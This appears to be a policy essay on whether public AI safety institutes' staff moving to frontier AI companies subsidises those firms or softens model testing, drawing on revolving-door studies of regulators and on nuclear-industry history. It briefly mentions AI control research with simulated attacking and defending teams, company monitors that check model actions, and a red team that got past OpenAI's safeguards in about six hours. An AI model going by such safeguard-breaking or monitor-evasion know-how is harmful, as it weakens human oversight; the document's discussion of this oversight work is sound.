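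Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to support a British AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. If the institute's Inspect toolkit became the industry standard, these firms could hire people who already knew it. The industry adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government has calculated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion by 2030 with the right support. Staff who left UK AISI for such firms would spread publicly funded skills within Britain. The firms would still have to compete with frontier companies on pay.

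British politicians have paid more attention to conflicts of interest than to the cost of training. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that invests in advanced research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Clifford's move is poor evidence that public institutes train staff for companies, because he chaired a funding body and had not learned to test models at public expense. No auditor appears to have published what Britain spends on training UK AISI staff who later join AI companies. An estimate would need to cover how long each person stayed, what their training cost,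 and which employer and country they went to next.

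## Whether the prospect of a company job weakens the public institute

The prospect of a company job could make a public institute's tests worse while the future recruit still works for the government. This is a more serious worry than subsidising companies' training, which would not by itself affect the quality of the tests. A researcher who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason not to annoy the company now. If enough colleagues hope for similar jobs, the whole institute may become gentler with the companies without anyone deciding that it should.

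A tester has many ways to go easy on a company. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing a task on each attempt, stopping after five attempts instead of ten cuts its chance of succeeding at least once from about 65% to 41%. The model looks safer, and the tester can truthfully say that time was short. The tester could also leave a fault in the testing software unfixed, or describe a worrying result in milder words, perhaps without noticing.

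The same ambition could have the opposite effect. A company hiring an evaluator will want someone who finds problems other people miss, and the best way for institute staff to show that skill is to find such problems. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call this the "human capital" hypothesis, and call the possibility that officials go easy on firms "rent seeking". They drew on a 1995 model by the economist Che, in which officials can build either technical expertise or connections, and choose whichever their future employers will pay for. In a related version of the model, the hope of leaving makes all officials work harder just to advertise their ability, so the agency should let them go even though it loses its best people.

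### Evidence that ambitious officials are tougher

deHaan and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the time they finished collecting data, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC. As signs of toughness, they used the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

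SEC lawyers who left for private firms had similar results to other SEC lawyers, but won more money in cases that produced damages. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers whose new firms were roughly in the middle of the range for this specialisation, those whose firms were in the top quarter won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive.

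To check whether these were simply the best lawyers, deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience and attendance at an elite law school. They also pointed out that good lawyers who left for other kinds of firm had not been unusually tough. A bigger problem is that the researchers could see only cases the SEC had already brought. In an article by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, deHaan conceded that the lawyers might have picked the easiest cases to win, or decided not to pursue certain companies. The study also found some signs of rent seeking. On some measures, enforcement was weaker among future specialists who worked in Washington, close to senior officials, and among those who went to firms with many former SEC staff.

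*Why regulators should go to work on Wall Street* (Pathe, 2014) reports a similar pattern among bank regulators. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi followed more than 35,000 careers through a professional networking site. They found that more regulators moved to banks when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators won jobs by going easy on banks. The economists proposed a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people join an agency to learn the rules and leave when banks most need someone who understands them.

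The data show when people moved, but they are weaker evidence of how leniently any one regulator had treated a future employer. Seru did not rule out favours in particular cases, and senior people often neglect their online profiles. When companies hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, regulators also have an incentive to make those rules complicated.

*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) covers the heads of 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who moved between government and business. These heads were also 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity, which fits the schooling theory. But *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), a summary of the work, counts people as revolving-door regulators only if they worked in business both before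 and after running the agency. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of hoping for a future job from the effect of having held an earlier one. Agency heads are also often political appointees, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of a young tester at a safety institute.

### Evidence that they are gentler

Joseph Kalmenovitz, who co-wrote that summary, has also worked on a study that suggests the opposite. American law bars senior federal employees from contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf for a year after they leave, but only if their base salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Employees can therefore avoid the ban by earning slightly less than the threshold.

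*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) looked for such people in the employment records of 22 million federal workers. In 33 of 166 agencies, suspiciously many salaries sat just below the threshold. Using a statistical model, the paper estimated that 49% of staff in those agencies would give up pay to stay under the threshold, by an average of about $6,400 a year. However, only 4.3% of the employees who could be tracked in those agencies ever earned within $5,000 below it.

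Their best evidence about conduct comes from the SEC, whose exemption from the ban ended in 2014. Salaries there clustered below the threshold only after that. SEC attorneys above the threshold, whose job prospects outside government had just worsened, then took more enforcement actions. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between leavers and stayers, who may differ in many other ways. It suggests that the prospect of an outside job had made these attorneys more lenient, whereas deHaan and colleagues had found that ambitious lawyers at the same agency were tougher.

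The most detailed evidence on how officials treat a particular future employer comes from patent examiners, who decide whether an inventor gets a patent. Many leave for the law firms that file the applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million American applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that went on to hire them. These patents were also worse, receiving 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents.

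An examiner who admires a firm might for that reason both approve its applications and want to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann express the problem as y = θx + η + ε, where y is the protection an examiner gives a firm, x is how much the examiner wants to work there, and η and ε are what the examiner thinks the firm deserves. Favouritism means that θ is above zero. Because η may be correlated with x, a researcher could find a link between grants and jobs even if θ were zero.

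To get around this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for factors that affect where examiners want to work but not whether a patent application deserves approval. One was location. Examiners who later left for a firm granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postcode area as that employer, even though those firms never hired them. They also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to take jobs, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Admiration does not easily explain all of this. Tabakovic and Wollmann still did not infer any explicit deals, since a shared understanding about whom not to upset would produce the same pattern.

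Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, followed 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled 1,588 corporate cases between 2001 and mid-2025. Of those prosecutors, 460 later went into private practice. A company had a 37% chance of a lenient outcome, such as a deal to avoid prosecution, if the prosecutor on its case later left for a private firm, and a 30% chance otherwise. The difference was clearest when a large law firm defended the company. Partners at such firms can earn about ten times a prosecutor's salary, which is close to the pay gap that AI testers face. Miller and Curry do not claim that the prospect of a job caused the leniency, because prosecutors' offices do not assign cases at random.

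### Why the results differ

The studies probably disagree partly because they start at different stages of a case. deHaan and colleagues studied cases after the SEC had filed charges, whereas Miller and Curry counted decisions not to prosecute a company. A lawyer who dropped the awkward cases and fought the rest hard could look tough in deHaan and colleagues' data but soft in Miller and Curry's.

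The employer's interests also matter. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more business when people fear the SEC, so a harsh SEC lawyer helps its business as well as showing obvious skill. A patent firm, by contrast, gains directly each time an examiner approves one of its applications. Patent examiners also have more room to do favours, because their supervisors check most decisions only as a formality, whereas SEC lawyers work with colleagues on a few large cases in open court.

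The same person can be tougher in general but gentler with one firm. Elisabeth Kempf, an economist at Chicago Booth, found that credit analysts who left rating agencies for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers overall, but somewhat less accurate about the companies they later joined. Kempf had few cases of analysts rating their future employers, and thought the benefits might well outweigh the harm.

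### Which of these jobs is most like testing AI

If an official could go on to work for any of hundreds of companies, going easy on one of them would leave most of the official's work unaffected. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that 495 directors and executives of large American companies had worked in government before their current jobs, but only 128 of them had moved within the same sector. AI evaluators have far fewer options, because their best-paid jobs are at a handful of companies, and the institute tests the models of nearly all of them. Kempf's exception for a future employer could therefore cover most of an evaluator's work.

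Testers, like patent examiners, deal directly with people who may hire them and make many small technical choices that a supervisor would struggle to check. Favouritism at the patent office was worst when firms were hiring, and AI companies are recruiting heavily.

Unlike a patent examiner, who can grant a firm a valuable patent, a tester at UK AISI or CAISI cannot approve or block anything. The companies also agreed not to ask individual British testers to identify themselves, so they may not know whom to reward for a lenient test, whereas the patent office puts the examiner's name on the cover sheet of every letter it sends. The testers' anonymity is only partial protection, because the field is small and the best-known researchers publish under their own names.

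The effect of a possible company job also depends on what the tester finds. When a red team breaks through a model's safeguards and reports it privately, the company can fix the weakness before customers or journalists discover it. Companies therefore have good reason to hire people who are skilled at this, so ambition should make red-teamers try harder. The British red team that got past OpenAI's safeguards in about six hours does not seem to have held back.

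The hope of a company job is more likely to soften work that could stop a company from releasing or selling a model, such as a finding that its safety case is inadequate or a public warning about a model already on sale. An evaluator might find the problem and report it in full to the company, but not press very hard when the company decides to go ahead. The human capital hypothesis is therefore more convincing about how evaluators look for flaws, and the rent-seeking hypothesis about how hard they press companies to act on them. An institute without legal powers depends heavily on that pressure to get companies to act.

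Nobody appears to have measured either effect at an AI institute. A study like Tabakovic and Wollmann's would compare how the same person tested a future employer and its rivals. Outsiders would find this hard to do at UK AISI, which has only about a hundred technical staff, who work in teams and keep many of their results confidential. The institute could make the comparison internally, but it would have to separate the effect of career hopes from another reason for leniency. Companies can withdraw the institute's access to their models, which puts pressure even on testers who plan to stay.

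### Christiano, Burns and Clifford

Three appointments in 2026 drew attention to people moving between AI companies and government. Only one of the people involved, Paul Christiano, had tested models at a public safety institute.

Christiano, who is still an adviser at CAISI, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his government work included evaluating frontier models for abilities that matter to national security. His situation is therefore close to the one critics have in mind, in which a government tester takes a post connected with a company whose products the government tests.

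Christiano's promise to stay out of all model evaluations at CAISI, not only OpenAI's, makes sense in such a small industry, because a harsh report on Anthropic could help OpenAI as much as a mild report on OpenAI would. But a recusal takes effect only once someone has a new post, and the rent-seeking hypothesis is about the months or years when they are hoping for one. There is little reason to suspect Christiano of having courted OpenAI, since he had already worked there and criticises it in public. If anything, his appointment suggests that a reputation for severity can help someone get a seat. Severity may be less help to a junior tester who is unknown outside the institute.

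In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was out within days. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version, which is that it picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the joining process. On either account, Burns barely worked at the institute, if at all.

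The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time over the company's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. That probably mattered more than any fear of lenient testing. Still, a past employer can affect an official's work. In *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, accounting professor Sara Toynbee describes research on SEC staff who review company accounts. Reviewers who had worked for Deloitte were less likely to spot an error in accounts that Deloitte had audited, even though they had nothing to gain from missing it. Reviewers from other large auditors showed the same bias toward their former firms. The bias faded over several years in government.

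On that evidence, CAISI would have had good reason to keep Burns away from tests of Anthropic's models for a while. Refusing to employ him at all had much greater drawbacks, because few people understand frontier models without having worked for a company that makes them. The British institute hired several of its leaders from such companies. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, left CAISI after three months. A rule against company experience would also discourage testers from trying company jobs, because they could never come back.

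Matt Clifford's case is about influence and confidential information more than testing. In early September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to remain chair of ARIA. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards. Five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would step down as chair. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, while The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out.

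ARIA, chaired by Matt Clifford, funds research and does not test models. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, Tom Darling, who runs a campaign for what it calls a fair AI transition, objected that ARIA's chair can still see confidential information about young British technology firms, some of which Anthropic might want to buy. Darling added that Clifford would keep this access while he stayed on as interim chair for six months. The problem was that Clifford would hold both posts at once, which an institute can forbid without stopping anyone from leaving.

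Darling wants a legal waiting period for policymakers who move to companies they were meant to regulate. Waiting periods may not achieve much on their own. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that extending the American ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13%.

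## Where former staff of public institutes have gone

At least nine people who left UK AISI or the original US AI Safety Institute have announced their next job or had it announced by their new employer. Three joined frontier companies, two of them as safety researchers. None has publicly taken a job in capability work, which is what most worries opponents of publicly funded training. Neither institute appears to publish how many people have left, so outsiders cannot tell what share of leavers these nine represent.

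### Into the companies

Tomek Korbak and Ollie Matthews both left UK AISI for safety research at OpenAI, and both had worked on AI control. The MATS fellowship lists Matthews as a former member of the institute's control team who now works on red-teaming and control in OpenAI's alignment team. It also lists him in its OpenAI stream, one of the groups in which established researchers supervise fellows, so he is presumably passing on some of what he learned to people outside OpenAI.

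Companies had few jobs for control specialists when UK AISI took up the subject. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving recalls that no developer had control measures in place at the time, so the institute's researchers had to simulate them, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using monitors that check what their models have done. Irving welcomes the change but does not credit former staff with it. Supporters of staff moving to companies can say that two frontier companies now use a practice the institute worked on early, while critics can say that OpenAI then hired two of the people who had learned it at public expense.

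Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the US institute, went to Anthropic as Head of Beneficial Deployments. According to Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*, she works to ensure that AI benefits all humanity. This is not a safety-testing role, and the description does not suggest that she helps make models more powerful. Kelly trained as a lawyer, advised the Obama and Biden White Houses, and helped grow a financial start-up that Capital One bought. Anthropic probably wanted her experience of government and business more than what she had learned about testing at the institute. Her move matters more to the revolving-door argument, because the institute she had led signed an access agreement with Anthropic in August 2024. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected that agreement.

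The complaint about subsidised training fits at most one of these three people. Kelly was not a researcher. Korbak had also worked at Anthropic, and according to MATS his doctorate at the University of Sussex focused on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies use to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. OpenAI might have hired him for that background alone. Matthews comes closest to the case critics describe, because he went straight from specialised work at the institute to similar work at a company. That work was safety research, so people who object only to public help for capability work have no complaint about him so far.

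ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired Korbak. That leaves Matthews as the only one of the nine still publicly known to hold a safety research job at a frontier company.

### To nonprofits and universities

The largest known group of leavers went to a nonprofit. In June 2026 Irving and researchers from UK AISI's alignment team launched Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. They launched it with the staff of Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants strong reasons to expect it to behave as intended. Founders Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the alignment team, and Resolution said more of the team's researchers were joining. The alignment team had been running the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme.

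The founders acknowledged that joining a frontier company would have given them easier access to models, better security and a view of how training was going. They stayed outside partly so that they could speak freely, because they think it will be "easier to be loud from the outside" if their research turns up only obstacles. They also believe that safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that people who join with a different plan tend to be drawn into urgent work on nearer-term systems.

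Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the right time to slow AI development was "now", or some time ago, but was less sure that any one company should slow down alone.

Irving also had family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Resolution has its main office. But *Reflections on AISI* also describes a change of mind about companies. On leaving Google DeepMind, Irving thought most safety research belonged inside AI developers, where researchers had deeper access to the best models. After two years in government, Irving called this "a bad take". Some experiments are still easiest inside a company, such as those that need full-scale reinforcement learning or full access to the internals of the most capable models, but Irving now thinks company researchers too easily mistake these for the important part of the field. This weakens the argument that safety researchers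 need to work beside the people building the models, although Irving was about to start an independent organisation and had a reason to think well of such organisations.

UK AISI loses as much when a researcher leaves for a nonprofit as when the same person leaves for OpenAI, and Resolution could take many more researchers. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, which is more than UK AISI receives in a year (£66 million, or about $89 million). It plans to hire experienced people and does not currently plan to take those who need a lot of mentoring, so other organisations, including public institutes, will have to train them.

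A nonprofit can therefore benefit from public training much as a company can. British taxpayers probably get more back from Resolution, because it intends to publish most of its research quickly, after checking for findings that others could misuse. Irving also still advises UK AISI. However, frontier companies can read the research too, and many of the researchers will live in California.

The other three leavers work mainly on policy, training and public debate. Tom Reed mostly tested models before their release while at UK AISI. He then joined the AI policy think tank GovAI, and now hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Peter Wallich was a senior risk adviser at the institute. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that he now develops programmes and mentors safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit.

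UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the British institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years. He became a doctoral student at Cambridge and a visiting fellow at Oxford. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* also lists him as a vice-chair leading the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with EU law. Through the code, he may have influenced safety practice at several companies without working for any of them.

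| Destination | Safety research | Capability work | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Korbak (until October 2026), Matthews | None known | Kelly |
| Nonprofit | Irving, Holness-Tofts, Pfau | None known | Reed, Wallich |
| University | None known | None known | Rajkumar |

None of the nine is clearly a government tester who moved to a company's own testing team, which is the move both sides of the argument tend to imagine. Only Reed describes pre-release testing as the main part of the job, and Reed did not join a company. Others outside this group may well have made that move.

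### How selective the sample is

The table leaves out several people with links to both sides. Paul Christiano still advises CAISI. Jade Leung remains vice-chair of UK AISI, and the Cabinet Office announced that she is adding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Matt Clifford was the prime minister's AI adviser until 2025, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, but was not on the institute's staff.

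Those who remain are far from a random sample. The founders of a nonprofit have to publicise it to raise money and recruit, and MATS published a profile of Matthews because he takes part in its programme. Someone who joins a team that trains more powerful models has less reason to announce the move, and may prefer that former colleagues do not notice. Job titles are little help in identifying such people, because OpenAI also gives capability staff the title that Korbak and Matthews both held, "Member of Technical Staff".

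Moves within government may be missing too. The New York Times reported that UK AISI draws some of its staff from British intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. People who return to such agencies are unlikely to say so online.

The unnamed leavers could greatly change the share known to have joined frontier companies. Eight of the nine named leavers worked at UK AISI, and two of those eight went to a frontier company. If 40 people have left UK AISI in total, the share could be anywhere from 5% (2 in 40, if none of the other 32 joined one) to 85% (34 in 40, if all of them did). The true figure is probably well inside that range, but we can't narrow it much from the named cases. The three founders of Resolution also left for the same joint venture, so they are weaker evidence than three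 people who decided separately. Kelly is the only named leaver from the American institute.

According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, 148 people had left the whole department by 2024. The official answer did not include how many came from the institute or where they went.

### Fellowship alumni as a rough guide

Programmes that train AI safety researchers have collected more information about their alumni, and some of the same people pass through both these programmes and the institutes. MATS's *Alan Cooney* describes a member of the fellowship's autumn 2022 cohort who went on to lead UK AISI's autonomous systems team. UK AISI researchers have also been MATS mentors.

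Christopher Clay looked up 647 current participants and alumni of nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of them, or about 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. If former UK AISI staff took such jobs at the same rate, about one in 22 would do so.

The 4.5% can include lawyers, salespeople and policy staff at frontier companies, so it doesn't measure how many fellows went into capability work. Kelly would count towards it if she had been a fellow. It would also miss someone on a safety team whose work mainly improved the product. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to classify the jobs, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and warned that the results were only a rough indication. More than a fifth of the 647 had also completed at least one other fellowship, so it is hard to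 credit any single programme with training them.

MATS gives a more favourable figure for its own alumni. It stated in an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of them work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The 80% presumably includes safety researchers at companies such as OpenAI, so it does not show how many alumni joined companies. The other 20% could be doing anything from capability work to an unrelated job.

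MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies, 106 of which it broke down by cohort. The share of respondents at a "frontier lab" reached 100% in two cohorts, one with four respondents and the other with 18. These shares are not placement rates. MATS warns that the people who chose to reply were disproportionately engaged and successful, and four people would be very few even in a random sample. If half of a large cohort worked at frontier companies, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that four alumni picked at random all did.

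A bigger problem is that the categories overlap. Across all the cohorts, the percentages work out at about 86 people at frontier labs and 101 at AI safety organisations, out of 106 respondents, so at least 81 people must be in both columns. Perhaps most of them worked on company safety teams, or perhaps their employers were classified too loosely. The written summary suggests loose classification, because it gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, whereas the column for those organisations never falls below 83%.

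When surveyed about what they thought they had gained, alumni mentioned research or technical skill most often (32 mentions), but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. If the same is true of UK AISI, a company that hires from it is partly paying for evidence that the person passed a demanding selection process. The institute has to select its staff anyway, so this part of their market value costs taxpayers little. An estimate of the public subsidy would then be too high if it attributed a researcher's whole pay rise to training.

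Fellows also differ from institute staff in ways that could raise or lower the figures. A MATS fellowship initially lasts 12 weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows stay for another six to twelve months. Many fellows are still looking for their first job in the field. UK AISI staff are often more experienced, so companies may try harder to recruit them. But many had already turned down far better-paid company jobs to work for the government, and they may turn down such jobs again. The fellowships rely largely on private money, so even perfect records of their alumni would not show what taxpayers get for their spending.

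### What better records would contain

Outsiders can already track researchers' moves between companies. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* describes Zeki Data's count of the researchers and advanced engineers joining and leaving each company. Google DeepMind hired about twelve for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio at Anthropic was 22 to one. A similar count for UK AISI would cover far fewer people, but public profiles alone would not be enough. The institute's website is little help with dates. Its page *Ollie Matthews*, for example, lists him as a research engineer without saying when he arrived or left.

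The British government checks politicians' new jobs more closely than those of institute staff. When Rishi Sunak, who had founded the institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic, officials reviewed his dealings with the company. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that he had met Anthropic once, at a roundtable, and that officials found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of the job. A junior tester who had spent months working on Anthropic's models would know much more that was useful to the company, but their move would probably leave no public record of this kind.

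To show where its staff go, each institute would need to record the employment dates, previous employer and main work there of everyone who has worked for it, including those who stay. For those who left, it would add their new employer, country and team, and check again after one year and after three. Korbak has already left OpenAI, Reed has changed jobs twice, and other researchers have left companies for METR, so a list of only the first job after leaving would soon be out of date.

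The hardest part would be deciding what counts as safety work. Two people could independently classify each job as safety work, capability work, both or neither, using definitions written in advance, and publish how often they disagreed. They would need a description of what each person does, since a team's name can be misleading. Former staff might refuse to give one, or their employers might forbid it, so the institute should also report how many jobs it could not classify.

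UK AISI could publish the results as yearly totals without names. CAISI might have to combine several years, because its staff is so small that readers could easily identify individual leavers. Both institutes could also follow people who turned down their job offers, which would help show what the leavers might have done without a public institute.

Repeated checks matter because a record of first jobs misses later moves out of safety work. If 20 former staff join safety teams at frontier companies and 18 are still doing safety work three years later, there is little sign that the public has been training capability researchers. If ten have instead moved to teams that build more powerful models, critics have a much stronger case that it has.

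## What nuclear power, banking and auditing show about staff who change sides

Too few people have moved from public AI safety institutes to frontier companies, and too recently, for anyone to measure what they changed there. Nuclear plants, banks and audit firms in the United States have hired from government for decades, and researchers can compare those hires with reactor shutdowns, share prices and corrected accounts. In all three industries, former government staff probably brought useful knowledge with them, but how much good that knowledge did depended heavily on who was checking their new employer's work.

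### From submarines to power stations

The best-known case began in the US Navy's reactor programme, which Admiral Hyman Rickover led from the 1940s. Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)* describes how carefully the programme chose and trained its people. Recruits for its headquarters had to come from the top tenth of their class at a reputable university. Each had three largely technical interviews with senior staff and a fourth with Rickover. Officers bound for nuclear ships spent six months studying theory and another six operating a real reactor, where they learned every job in the plant, including those of the sailors they would command. By the mid-1960s the Navy took these officers straight from universities and its own academy, so they had few habits to unlearn.

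Many of them later went into civilian nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. Its first chief executive, Dennis Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral from Rickover's programme. Pate (2015), a later chief executive who had also worked for Rickover, counted 65 veterans of the programme among INPO's roughly 400 employees by about 1990. More than 20 of the 65 had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser, and nine of the top 11 executives had served in the nuclear Navy. By INPO's 35th year, six of the seven people who had run it had Navy nuclear experience.

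Veterans worked in the rest of the industry too. At some plants they made up more than half of the control-room operators, and by the mid-1990s over a dozen retired admirals had taken jobs with power companies. Two more had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the plants, between 1984 and 1991. An operator who wanted to stop work and check something might therefore have had a boss, an INPO reviewer and a federal regulator who had all learned to do the same. Such an operator would be in a much better position than a lone recruit who wants a large company to change its ways.

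Personal contacts also helped. In 1989, a few weeks before power companies from around the world were due to found an international version of INPO in Moscow, a senior official at the US Department of Energy ordered INPO to stop. Pate reached the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, at home on a Saturday and left Watkins's office the following Monday with a signed letter withdrawing the order. Watkins, a retired admiral, had once held the same post under Rickover as Pate. The new association probably made reactors safer, but a company could use the same kind of friendship to escape an inconvenient safety order.

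Pate believed that these veterans took Rickover's standards with them, and that this did much to lift American plants from among the worst performers in the world to among the best. He was not a neutral witness, since he was defending a former boss's legacy and had led INPO during much of the recovery. But the improvement was real. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO gave to a presidential commission in 2010. A typical reactor's output had risen from 63% of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91%. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average plant, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had dropped by a factor of six.

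### What INPO had besides Navy veterans

The veterans joined an organisation that could put strong pressure on a badly run plant. Teams from INPO and other power companies reviewed every American reactor about once every two years, and INPO gave the findings to the plant owner's chief executive in person. INPO's rating of a plant affected the owner's premiums with the industry's collective insurer. During its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut a plant or delay starting one until they had fixed particular safety problems.

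These reviews spread good practice without anyone changing employer. Some 13,000 experts had taken part by 2010, and the visitors from other companies took better methods home. It is hard to credit the improvement to the Navy veterans alone, because thousands of people who may never have served in the Navy were learning from other plants at the same time.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the nuclear industry's transformation after Three Mile Island, Rees treats the transformation as a surprising success for self-regulation and gives a chapter each to "industrial morality" and "communal pressure". The Navy veterans presumably contributed most to the morality, but the pressure came from the companies' shared interests. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists some of these. The companies could operate only with the government's permission, and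 the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performer. Only 26 companies had reactors, at 66 sites, which also made it easier for them to monitor each other.

Even so, INPO did not prevent some serious failures. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes two plants where staff could not get managers to deal with known problems. At Millstone in Connecticut, workers kept quiet because they feared retaliation, and all three reactors had to shut down in early 1996. Workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio spoke up, but managers repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection of the reactor vessel because of the cost and the pressure to restart quickly. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of metal, leaving less than half an inch to hold back the reactor's cooling water.

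INPO had been reviewing plants for well over a decade when these problems came to light. According to Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to intervene to make the owners repair their safety cultures at these plants and several others. The commission also made mistakes. It had thought Davis-Besse was the safest plant in its region and had moved inspectors elsewhere. But it could fine the owners and keep their reactors shut, which a conscientious worker at Davis-Besse could not do.

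The Navy relied on formal controls as well as good habits. In 1963 it lost the submarine USS Thresher and the 129 people aboard. Within 54 days it introduced SUBSAFE, a system to stop submarines from flooding, which is described by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third authority enforces the safety rules. One of SUBSAFE's principles is that it rests on written procedures and is "not personality-driven". From 1915 until SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. By the time of the commission's report, it had lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. An officer who left for a power company could bring the Navy's caution, but not this division of powers.

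Japan's experience suggests that staff movement between government and industry can do harm where the government's side is weak. Japanese officials often retired into jobs at nuclear companies, and company experts moved into government posts. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), the regulator had too few technical experts of its own and depended on current and retired industry engineers to help write its rules. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The operator of the Fukushima plant admitted falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. After the 2011 accident, investigators concluded that the industry had captured the regulator.

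The National Research Council accepted that experts in a field as specialised as nuclear power would often need to move between the industry and its regulator, but it objected to a system in which those moves merged the interests of the two and shut everyone else out. It also concluded that companies need an independent regulator to maintain a strong safety culture. The United States had such a regulator, with powers over every plant, when its Navy veterans changed jobs.

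### A habit that misled people at Three Mile Island

Navy training may also have contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, which led the industry to found INPO. The reactor there had a tank called a pressuriser, in which a cushion of steam above the water kept the pressure steady. Operators of such reactors learn not to let this tank fill with water, because without the cushion a small disturbance can cause a damaging surge in pressure. In the accident, a valve at the top of the pressuriser stuck open and coolant escaped. Steam forming elsewhere in the system raised the water level in the pressuriser even as the reactor lost coolant. The operators concluded that they had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, which helped to uncover the core.

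In a common account of the accident, the operators had learned this fear of a full pressuriser in the nuclear Navy. The habit made more sense on a submarine, where the reactor is much smaller and gives off far less heat after shutdown, so the crew has more time to deal with a leak. If this account is right, a good safety habit became dangerous when operators brought it from submarines to a power plant.

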